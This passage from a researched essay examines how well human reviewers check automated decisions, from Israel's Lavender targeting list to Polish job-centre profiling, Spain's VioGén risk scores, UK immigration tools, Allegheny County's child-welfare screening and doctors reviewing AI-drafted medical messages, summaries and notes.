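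The army may have held some of that evidence. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a separate military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the two armed wings. According to the magazine's sources, the list draws on the groups' internal documents, and the army has confirmed that the database exists. If officers had these documents in the first weeks of the war, they could have used them as a second source for a name, though the documents would not have shown who was carrying a particular phone.

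The officers said that before this war, staff cross-checked the evidence on each human target by hand, but they had only a few dozen senior commanders to investigate. At one hour per name, which is probably too little, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to check 37,000 names. At 20 seconds per name, the same analysts would finish in about two hours.

### The argument for accepting errors

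Some of the officers defended the practice. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and that in war one accepts the margin of error and the civilian deaths that come with it. A third described the rule as "you know that statistically it's fine".

B.'s point has some force, because Lavender should be compared with a list that angry and hurried people would have made by hand, and that list could have been worse. This is a reason to prefer Lavender's list but not to leave it unchecked, and the only reason the officers gave for not checking it was the time it would take. The practice they described would also break the army's own rules, which require officers to assess every strike individually and forbid them to approve strikes by category.

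In an opinion essay, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that examining attacks one at a time, as the laws of war do, reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. If the officers' account is right, the most important approval came before B. saw any names. Whoever authorised general use of the list after the sample check accepted thousands of wrong entries in one decision. B. and his colleagues then approved the names one by one, with no way to tell which were wrong.

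The officers described a similar shortcut for judging harm to civilians. Under international law, the test is whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two of the sources said that for junior militants the army instead set a fixed limit, which one put at 15 civilians and the other at 20. An officer can compare an estimate with a limit in seconds. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the IDF acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

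### The army's account

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. In a longer explanation published that June and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) wrote that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for targeting them. It said that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

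Much of the IDF's explanation is compatible with the officers' testimony. The officers did not claim that Lavender launched strikes by itself, and both sides describe people approving targets, but they disagree about what the approval involved. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did during particular weeks. These accounts could both be accurate if staff didn't follow the rules. The IDF's explanation includes no figures for how long analysts spent on a name or how many names they rejected, which would bear most directly on the dispute.

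The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants, according to footage obtained by +972 Magazine. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture is the best evidence in Abraham's article that does not depend on anonymous witnesses. It supports the account of how such software works, but it does not show how carefully officers reviewed the results. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

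An Israeli military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed five stages of approval. Intelligence staff work first, followed by planners, legal advisers and a commander, and new information can still change the decision after that. On this account, B. saw only the beginning of the process, and others could have caught what he missed, depending on what information reached them. Planners can choose a smaller bomb, and a commander can decide that too many civilians are nearby, but neither will discover that the phone belongs to the target's brother unless somebody rechecks the intelligence behind the name. The source said that the legal advisers do review the intelligence, which would be a safeguard if they see more than the analysts' conclusion.

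### What later reporting added

In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary whose title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. In it, 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing of Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, one interviewee said that Lavender had a 15% margin of error and had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. These figures may differ from those of 2024 because the threshold was lower, because they count phones instead of people, or because the interviewee was mistaken. The interviewee also said that a strike based on Lavender's analysis had killed an elderly woman and her family. If Lavender had marked the woman herself, the check for a male target should have stopped the strike. The newspaper notes that the film gives no date, place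 or second source for the incident.

Abraham worked on both the film and the 2024 article, so the film does not independently confirm the article. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of the film's reporting had already appeared in +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian. The Guardian's April 2024 report drew on the same six officers as the article. The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

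The IDF answered with a ten-page document. In it, the IDF says that the interviewees usually describe only the early intelligence stages, and that its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (Fabian, *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*). The film-makers reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations.

A separate investigation, which drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 soldiers and officials, supports part of the testimony. It found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even if up to 20 civilians might die. That number matches the higher of the two limits that Abraham's sources gave, but the finding doesn't show how carefully the officers weighed each case or test the 20-second figure.

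Woodcock and Rehak conclude that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. Rehak cites journalists' investigations when describing the data that Lavender uses, so their conclusion depends on that reporting being right, and their analysis adds no new firsthand evidence for it.

Abraham's witnesses disagree about the timing. Several said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that a few weeks later the army was tracking everyone on them. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, most of those strikes came before the sample check that supposedly justified them.

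## Case officers and risk scores in Poland, Spain, Britain and Allegheny County

Public offices use automated scores to help decide who gets job training, police protection or a visit from a social worker. The official who approves the result often knows more about the case than Cigna's doctors or the Israeli officers did, because she has just interviewed the person. Even so, staff in Poland and Spain rarely changed what the computer proposed, according to reports from those countries. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers rejected about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations, and a software fault let researchers check whether they rejected the right ones.

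### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, describes software that used 24 pieces of information. Eight, such as age, gender and disability, came from the registration form, and the clerk collected the rest in an interview at the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each reply to an answer from a list, which had 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the final score determined the profile.

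The profile determined what help a person could apply for. The first profile was for people who would probably find work soon. The second, which received most of the resources, was for people who lacked skills or education but seemed promising. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and most job centres had little to offer them. Figures from HIIG, a Berlin research institute, put 2% of the unemployed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, point out that profiling also deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal.

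The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, and the software let clerks accept or refuse it. Early statistics suggest that they refused just under one in 100 profiles. AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Accepting the profile presumably left them with less to explain.

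In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some may have objected to having three profiles at all, which a clerk could not fix by moving one person from the third to the second. Still, given these results, the rare refusals are weak evidence that staff thought the software was nearly always right.

The one-in-100 figure may also miss some disagreements. A clerk who thought the third profile was wrong for someone could choose a different answer from the list during the interview, and the software would then produce the profile she wanted without recording a refusal. AlgorithmWatch says some decisions may have been adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations, though it does not say how.

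In many areas the computer's result was final, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment. The national rate does not show such differences. It would still have been 1% if a tenth of the job centres had changed 10% of their profiles and the others had changed none. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish tool, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. It traces the quality of oversight to policy, the organisation, the profession and the technology.

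Clerks could do nothing about some of the system's faults. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, because the scoring rules treated women differently from men and put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third profile more often. Joanna Mazur of the University of Warsaw later found discrepancies between the law and the algorithm that went far beyond technical adaptation and indicated political decisions. A clerk could confirm that the answers were correct and the points added up, yet still approve a result that departed from the law.

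The system ended after a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court, and the clerks' review played no part. The court held that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Spanish police and the VioGén score

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer enters her answers to a set of questions into VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of another attack. The police use the result to decide on protective measures. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband in Madrid in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next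 day, and seven weeks later he killed her and then himself.

According to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers keep VioGén's automatic score in 95% of cases, although they are allowed to change it. They raise the risk in only 5% of cases, according to text from the audit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. Together, these figures imply that officers almost never lower the score. That would make sense for an officer, because if she raises a score needlessly, the police spend some time protecting a woman who didn't need it, but if she lowers one and an attack follows, the officer may be blamed for the change.

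The 95% figure deserves some caution because an outside auditor could not check it against the interior ministry's own logs. The Spanish foundation Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, but the ministry did not take it up. Eticas then examined VioGén from outside, as part of its project to reverse-engineer automated systems (Eticas, 2024). It interviewed lawyers and women who had been through the process, and says that neither group was representative.

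According to the audit, officers raise the risk even less often when they feel overworked, which is one clue to why they keep the score. Overwork does not make the score more accurate, so if the pattern is real, officers leave at least some scores unchanged because they lack time. However, busy stations might also receive different kinds of case, and the evidence on workload is based on how officers felt.

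AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely blindly on the software. An officer without this training could hear everything the woman says and still not recognise a warning sign that the form leaves out. In the catch-rate formula, the officer's o would be 1, because the officer has the evidence, but the officer's d could be low.

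Hemid's death does not by itself show that VioGén miscalculated. If, to use invented numbers, one in 5,000 women with a low score were later killed, there would be 20 deaths among 100,000 such women even if the software estimated every risk correctly. But that defence only works if officers and judges understand "low" to mean a small chance rather than safe. Some victims' organisations reject the label altogether, because reporting an abuser to the police puts the woman at high risk if he treats the report as a challenge.

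Both press accounts describe VioGén as useful overall. The Star reports that it has reduced repeat attacks, and AlgorithmWatch found hardly anyone who thinks women would be better off without it. The interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, so the 95% figure applies to officers' use of the earlier version.

### A reason for rejecting, none for accepting

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should do next in immigration cases. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials in which IPIC makes recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the country. According to the group, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

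A November 2024 decision notice from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, includes the Home Office's own description of IPIC. The system applies "business rules", fixed conditions that include or exclude a record, and returns a list of cases in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office says that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, that IPIC is not trained on data, and that the system "provides recommendations only".

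The absence of targets removes one kind of pressure, such as the one STAT described at naviHealth, but accepting a recommendation is still easier than rejecting it. Suppose an official handles 100 recommendations a day, ten of them wrong, and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Rejecting all ten takes half an hour longer than accepting them. She will probably write the explanation when she is sure a recommendation is wrong. If she only has a doubt, she could settle it by reading further, but that also takes time, and she may then have to write the explanation as well.

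An office has good reason to ask officials to explain rejections, because it can learn where the rules go wrong and notice an official who rejects recommendations arbitrarily. If it asked for the same explanation with every acceptance, the writing in this example would take five hours a day.

Neither the Home Office's statement to the ICO nor Privacy International's criticism shows how often staff reject a recommendation. In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* says that guidance to case workers is unclear and inconsistent, that "design nudges" encourage acceptance, and that in some cases human involvement may be too small to count in law. In May 2026 the group's page on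 the complaint still listed no outcome.

| System | What the official had besides the score or recommendation | What disagreement required | How often officials disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | The unemployed person, in an interview | Refusing the profile in the software, with possible trouble from a supervisor | Just under 1 in 100 profiles |
| VioGén | The woman's own account | Changing the score, without clear instructions on when to do so | About 1 in 20 scores |
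| IPIC | The person's immigration records | A written explanation | Unknown |
| Allegheny County's tool | The call to the hotline and the family's records | A supervisor's approval, for the highest-risk cases | About 1 in 3 of those cases |

The Polish and Spanish rates in the last column cover all results, while the Allegheny County figure covers only cases the tool had singled out, so the column cannot be used to rank the officials.

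### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

The override rate combines correct and mistaken overrides. If e is the share of the system's results that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct results that the official changes by mistake, then the override rate r is

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

An office that counts overrides knows only r, and many combinations of the other three variables produce the same r. In each of these invented cases, clerks change ten out of 1,000 profiles.

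| Explanation | Wrong profiles at the start | Wrong profiles the clerks notice | What the clerks change | Wrong profiles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | 10 | 10 | 10 wrong profiles | 0 |
| Overrides are costly | 200 | 160 | 10 wrong profiles | 190 |
| Clerks pay little attention | 200 | 10 | 10 wrong profiles | 190 |
| Clerks give in to insistent clients | 200 | 0 | 10 correct profiles | 210 |

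The ministry would see a 1% override rate in every row, which would not show whether the software works or whether clerks approve its decisions without checking them. Where overrides are difficult to make, the office could correct more mistakes by changing its rules, because the clerks already know about 160 of them. Where clerks give cases little attention, making overrides easier would achieve almost nothing.

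A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because officials who distrust every machine would change many correct results, a habit psychologists call algorithm aversion. If a manager responded to criticism of the Polish system by requiring clerks to override 10% of profiles, they could easily do so without improving accuracy.

The override rate becomes informative once somebody knows how many results were wrong. Officials cannot correct more errors than they make changes, so the share of errors they catch is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If an independent check had found that 10% of Polish profiles were wrong, a 1% override rate would have meant that clerks caught at most one wrong profile in ten. For VioGén, a 5% override rate and a 10% error rate would put the limit at one in two, which is much less conclusive.

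An official who changed 5% of scores at random would change about 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, so c and f would be equal and her review would contribute nothing. To show that officials use judgement, an office has to show that they override a larger share of the wrong scores than of the correct ones.

### The data that would settle it

As with Cigna's denials, experienced staff would have to decide a random sample of cases again from the full record, without seeing the score or the first official's decision. Comparing their decisions with the system's results gives an estimate of e, and comparing both with the first official's decisions gives c and f. In Poland, a random sample of 1,000 cases would have contained only about ten overrides, so the office would have to sample extra overrides and adjust the totals to account for them.

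That would reveal how many errors got through but not why. To identify inattention, the office needs logs of which records officials opened and for how long. To find out whether officials notice errors and let them pass, it could ask some of them to note their own judgement before the score appears. It could also make overrides easier in some offices and leave the rules unchanged in others. If overrides then increased and the additional ones were mostly right, the old rules had been suppressing good judgement. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on the effort of correcting an error.

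Later events are a less reliable guide, because the official's decision affects them. If a Spanish officer raises a woman's score and the police protect her, they may prevent an attack, and the higher score will then look unnecessary. Job centres have a similar problem, since a person in the third profile may stay unemployed because the profile barred her from training.

An office could directly measure how often reviewers catch wrong scores by planting some deliberately, but few would attach an invented low score to a real report of violence. In Allegheny County, however, a software fault showed officials false scores.

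### The fault in Allegheny County's tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with this decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how the workers used it up to December 2017.

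For each child in a report, the tool uses public records to predict the probability that the authorities will later place the child outside the home and the probability that somebody will call the hotline about the child again. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20, where each step covers a twentieth of the cases, and shows the worker only the highest of all the children's scores. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker may still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. A report in which one child scores 14 for placement and 19 for another call would show a 19 but would not get the label.

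Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating scores from faulty data. Its queries to the live database sometimes returned a zero instead of a count or a "yes", so the scores left out parts of some families' histories. Workers could still look up the missing information in the county's records.

The researchers used those records to recalculate the scores the tool should have shown, and compared them with the scores workers saw. The two were usually equal or close. The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports on families already under investigation, and reports without a score, because workers had either no choice or no score to follow. That left 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

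### How workers treated the wrong scores

Workers screened in 66% of all reports labeled "mandatory" and 57% of those given the label only because of a miscalculation. So they overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones. The override rate for correct labels must be somewhat lower than 34%. If one label in five was wrong, for example, it would be about 32%. The workers did better than chance, since they overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

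Call workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and around 30% of the others. They screened in reports that deserved the "mandatory" label about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore largely avoided the omission errors that Skitka's students made.

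These results would also appear if the workers had ignored the tool. A worker who never looks at the score decides from the call and the records, so her decisions follow the true risk more closely than they follow the faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues address this by comparing the periods before and after the launch. Before the tool existed, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have deserved the label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate stayed near 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for, but the workers now chose more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones.

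It is odd that workers screened in more of the most serious reports once the tool arrived if the displayed score made no difference to how they treated those reports. Perhaps the tool led workers to consult the records more often, whatever score it displayed. Or the groups with very wrong scores may have been too small for a difference to show. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

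Social workers' visits partly check the screening decisions, because the social worker decides during the visit whether the family should receive services. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those with an understated score led to services, compared with 15% of the others. The share of investigated reports that led to new services rose from 18% to 21% after the launch. But social workers do not visit when a report is screened out, so the visits cannot be used to determine how many of the overridden labels should have stood.

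### What the workers had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the workers' success to the information they could use. The workers had heard the call or had its contents, and they could open a data system with hundreds of facts about the family, including the history that the tool had lost. They also had time to look. The fault affected the summary but not the underlying record. In the catch-rate formula, both o and d were probably well above zero.

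The workers had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether later hires, who might never have developed that skill, would catch as many errors. Bainbridge predicted this loss of skill in operators who only watch a machine.

The tool displayed a number without any reasons. The researchers think a list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, because a worker who knew about three earlier investigations would have noticed a zero in that row. But they think a neat list might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records, and the workers would then have missed more.

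Override rates differed greatly between Allegheny County and Poland, although supervisors were involved in both. This may be partly because they were involved at different times. In Allegheny County, supervisors approved overrides beforehand and so shared responsibility for them, while Polish clerks acted alone and feared questions later. The comparison can only suggest this explanation, because the Polish clerks also had less time and the Polish rate covers all profiles.

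### The limits of one office's accident

The fault was a natural experiment, in which chance did roughly what a researcher would have done on purpose. It happened in a real office and involved real children, and no ethics committee would have allowed anyone to arrange it. But the wrong scores went to families whose history the faulty queries had dropped, not to families chosen at random, and workers may recognise such families more easily than they would spot another kind of mistake. The researchers also could not change one condition at a time to find out whether the records, the training or the available time made the difference.

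In this study, a displayed score is "wrong" if it differs from the recalculated one. The recalculated score is still only a prediction and can itself be wrong about the child. A family with a recalculated placement score of 17 and a displayed score of 18 counts as wrongly scored, although sending a social worker there would hardly be a mistake. A worker may also have good reason to screen out a correctly scored report, for instance because the call concerned something trivial. The county never expected workers to follow the score in every case.

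The recalculation also used some information that emerged after the call, such as when an investigation identified a different adult as the abuser. If visits to screened-in families added alarming information to the records, the recalculated scores would have been higher for those families, making the workers look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention such changes but think they probably had little effect on the scores compared with the false zeros.

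### Did overrides reduce racial disparities?

Child-welfare agencies in the United States investigate Black families more often than white families, and critics feared that the tool would widen the gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the launch, workers screened in slightly fewer reports on Black children and slightly more on white children. Among reports that should have had the "mandatory" label, the screen-in rate rose for both groups, a little more for white children, and did not appear to vary with neighbourhood poverty. They concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities.

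Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues gave the workers more credit in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated that if the county had followed the tool alone, the screen-in rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers told the researchers they considered the whole situation and allowed for what the tool could not take into account.

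County officials called this research hypothetical and said that workers could always override the tool. The objection is partly fair, because the county had never let the tool decide alone and the size of the gap depends on the rule the researchers used to turn scores into decisions. But comparing the workers' decisions with the tool's alone is the only way to learn what the overrides contribute. The workers' ability to override the tool, which the officials cited, is the part of the process that Cheng and colleagues had found valuable.

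Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan instead compared the county's decisions before and after the launch, and concluded that the tool had narrowed racial gaps. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped to develop the tool. Their conclusion and Cheng and colleagues' could both be true, although they seem to conflict. For example, if the gap had been 12 points before the launch, 20 for the tool alone and 9 for workers using the tool, then introducing the tool would have reduced the gap from 12 points to 9, and without workers' overrides it would have been 20.

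A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the overrides were correct. The screen-in rates would look the same whether workers spared Black families needless investigations or left some Black children in danger. Later outcomes may not show which happened, because the available ones are further hotline calls and removals from home. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, those outcomes contain the same bias that the workers may have been correcting. To find out, independent reviewers would have to read the files of overridden reports on both Black and white children, without knowing the score or the family's race.

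## Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages and record summaries

The call workers in Allegheny County could compare a score with a call they had just heard. Doctors who work with language models review written replies to patients, summaries of medical histories and notes about visits. They can disagree with the software more easily than the Polish clerks could, because they can edit or delete a draft without explaining why. But any error they miss goes out under their name or enters the patient's record.

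### From the patient's message to the inbox

American patients can write to their doctors through an online portal. Primary care doctors receive almost 50 of these messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. In some clinics, a language model drafts a reply from the patient's message and parts of the chart, such as the notes from the latest visit. The doctor sees both the message and the draft in her inbox and can send the draft, edit it or write her own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that live trials mainly used the inbox of Epic, a common patient-record system, often with OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

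Unlike Cigna's doctors, a doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply has some of the evidence in front of her, because the patient's message is short and comes with the draft. The rest of the chart takes longer to read. Even reading both would not help her catch some errors, such as outdated medical advice in the draft.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

In 2025, Joshua Biro and his colleagues published a simulation of this work in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four drafts contained significant errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous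 complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed 66.6% of the errors on average. The average should be slightly higher, at least 67.5%, if 15 physicians missed the child's illness and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors. Skitka's students did about as well, following 65% of wrong instructions.

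Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that monitors its doctors by counting edits would have recorded those physicians as careful reviewers. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

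### The child with the stomach bug

Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin to use sugar and burns fat instead, which makes the blood acidic. Children with the condition often vomit and have stomach pain, as with a stomach infection. They are usually also very thirsty and urinate a lot, and some breathe fast and deeply. The message in the simulation described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave general information about stomach viruses, an error that five of the 20 physicians noticed.

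A physician could become suspicious only by reading the parent's message closely and thinking about it before accepting the draft. If she read the draft first, the vomiting would fit a stomach bug and the thirst could be mistaken for a sign of dehydration. The researchers suggest that a plausible diagnosis makes it harder to consider others, though the simulation did not test this.

In a real clinic, she could then open the chart and look for a diabetes diagnosis or a recent blood sugar result. Finding neither would not rule out diabetes, because some families learn that a child has it only when ketoacidosis develops. She would have to phone the parent and arrange a blood test that day, whereas sending the draft takes one click. A better chart summary would not have helped much with this error, because the decisive signs were already in the message.

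To catch the error in the vaccination advice, a physician had to know the current guidance or look it up, because neither the message nor the chart showed that the advice was outdated.

The simulation had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so it cannot show how many would have mistaken the illness for a stomach bug on their own. It was also small. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be between one in ten and one in two. In practice, doctors know many of their patients and bear the consequences of a wrong reply, which should make them more careful. But faulty drafts are probably rarer in practice than the simulation's four in 18, and the prevalence effect suggests that doctors would miss a larger share of rarer errors.

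### What a summary of the record leaves out

Language models also summarise patients' charts for doctors who have no time to read them. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the reading takes. Seven general practitioners (GPs) wrote 70 invented patient records, each covering ten consultations. A doctor who had not written the record needed a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read it, and a standard British GP appointment lasts ten minutes.

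That doctor and GPT-4 then each summarised the record in about 100 words, and three other doctors rated both summaries with the full record at hand. Across the 70 records, the raters found 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. They judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information but more likely to include superfluous details. The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. The raters recognised the author about 90% of the time, which may have influenced their scores. Still, the result suggests that relying on summaries written by people would also be risky, since anyone who reduces ten consultations to 100 words has to leave most of the content out.

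A summary can mislead without looking odd. In one, GPT-4 mistakenly mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The record did show a higher dose of metformin, but the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower one. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened. A doctor who read only the summary might add a second drug. She would have to open the entry for that consultation to discover the mistake, and the summary gives her no reason to do so.

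Hospital records are much longer. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) worked with 5,000 hospital stays whose notes averaged about 580 sentences each. They point out that a reader can check an invented statement by looking for its source, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To find one, she would have to read the record, decide what matters and see whether the summary covers it, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

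Lin and colleagues built a program that learns from old clinician-written summaries which sentences clinicians tend to include, then flags similar sentences that an AI summary does not cover. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten per summary as meaningful omissions. Because the program learns from clinicians' summaries, it will tend to miss whatever clinicians habitually leave out.

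A summary can also misstate how severe a finding is. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on summaries that an AI tool produced inside their patient-record system. Most of the feedback was positive, but one summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate", an error that could influence a decision about treatment.

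### Broader conclusions than the research supports

Doctors may also ask a chatbot to summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. A model might drop the numbers, so that a finding about some of the participants becomes a claim about patients in general. It might change "reduced" to "reduces", which extends a past result to the present. It might also turn a finding into a recommendation.

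Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did, and the number rose to 80 when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. The accuracy instruction made broad conclusions more common across the models that received it, so a doctor who adds such a request may trust the summary more even though it is more likely to overgeneralise.

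Human experts did better here than in the comparison of patient records. Summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not differ significantly from the original articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times the odds for an expert's summary of the same article. (Odds are the number of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the number without one, so this does not mean that five times as many summaries had one.)

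The measure is strict because it counts a change of tense even if no reader would act differently. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Anthropic's Claude models did not broaden conclusions significantly more than the original abstracts did, while Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened them in about 70% of cases. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and later models may behave differently.

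### Notes that software drafts from a conversation

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the note that the doctor will sign. The doctor took part in the conversation, so she starts with better evidence than someone reading a summary of a stranger's chart, but that evidence is her memory of the visit, which fades.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts from 11 real visits. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 drafts, and 88 were omissions. They argue that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement in a draft but has to recall missing information unaided, which gets harder after she has seen several more patients.

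At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes during two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' own ratings of 356 drafts. In 19 of them (5.3%), the physician found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed. The 5.3% is a minimum, because the physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

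Two reviews, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* and *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, cite further counts of inventions and omissions, made by Asgari and colleagues and by Grolleau and colleagues. The table lists these counts with the Davis results and two counts that Lin and colleagues cite.

| What the model wrote | Inventions | Omissions | Cited or reported by |
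|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summaries inside a patient-record system | 5 in 147 | 46 in 147 | Lin and colleagues |
| Summaries of emergency visits (GPT-4) | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries | Lin and colleagues |
| Clinical summaries (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 in 100 | 25 in 100 | *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* |
| Scribe drafts at Davis | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | Taylor and colleagues |
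| Clinical notes in 18 test set-ups | 1.47% of sentences | 3.45% | *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* |

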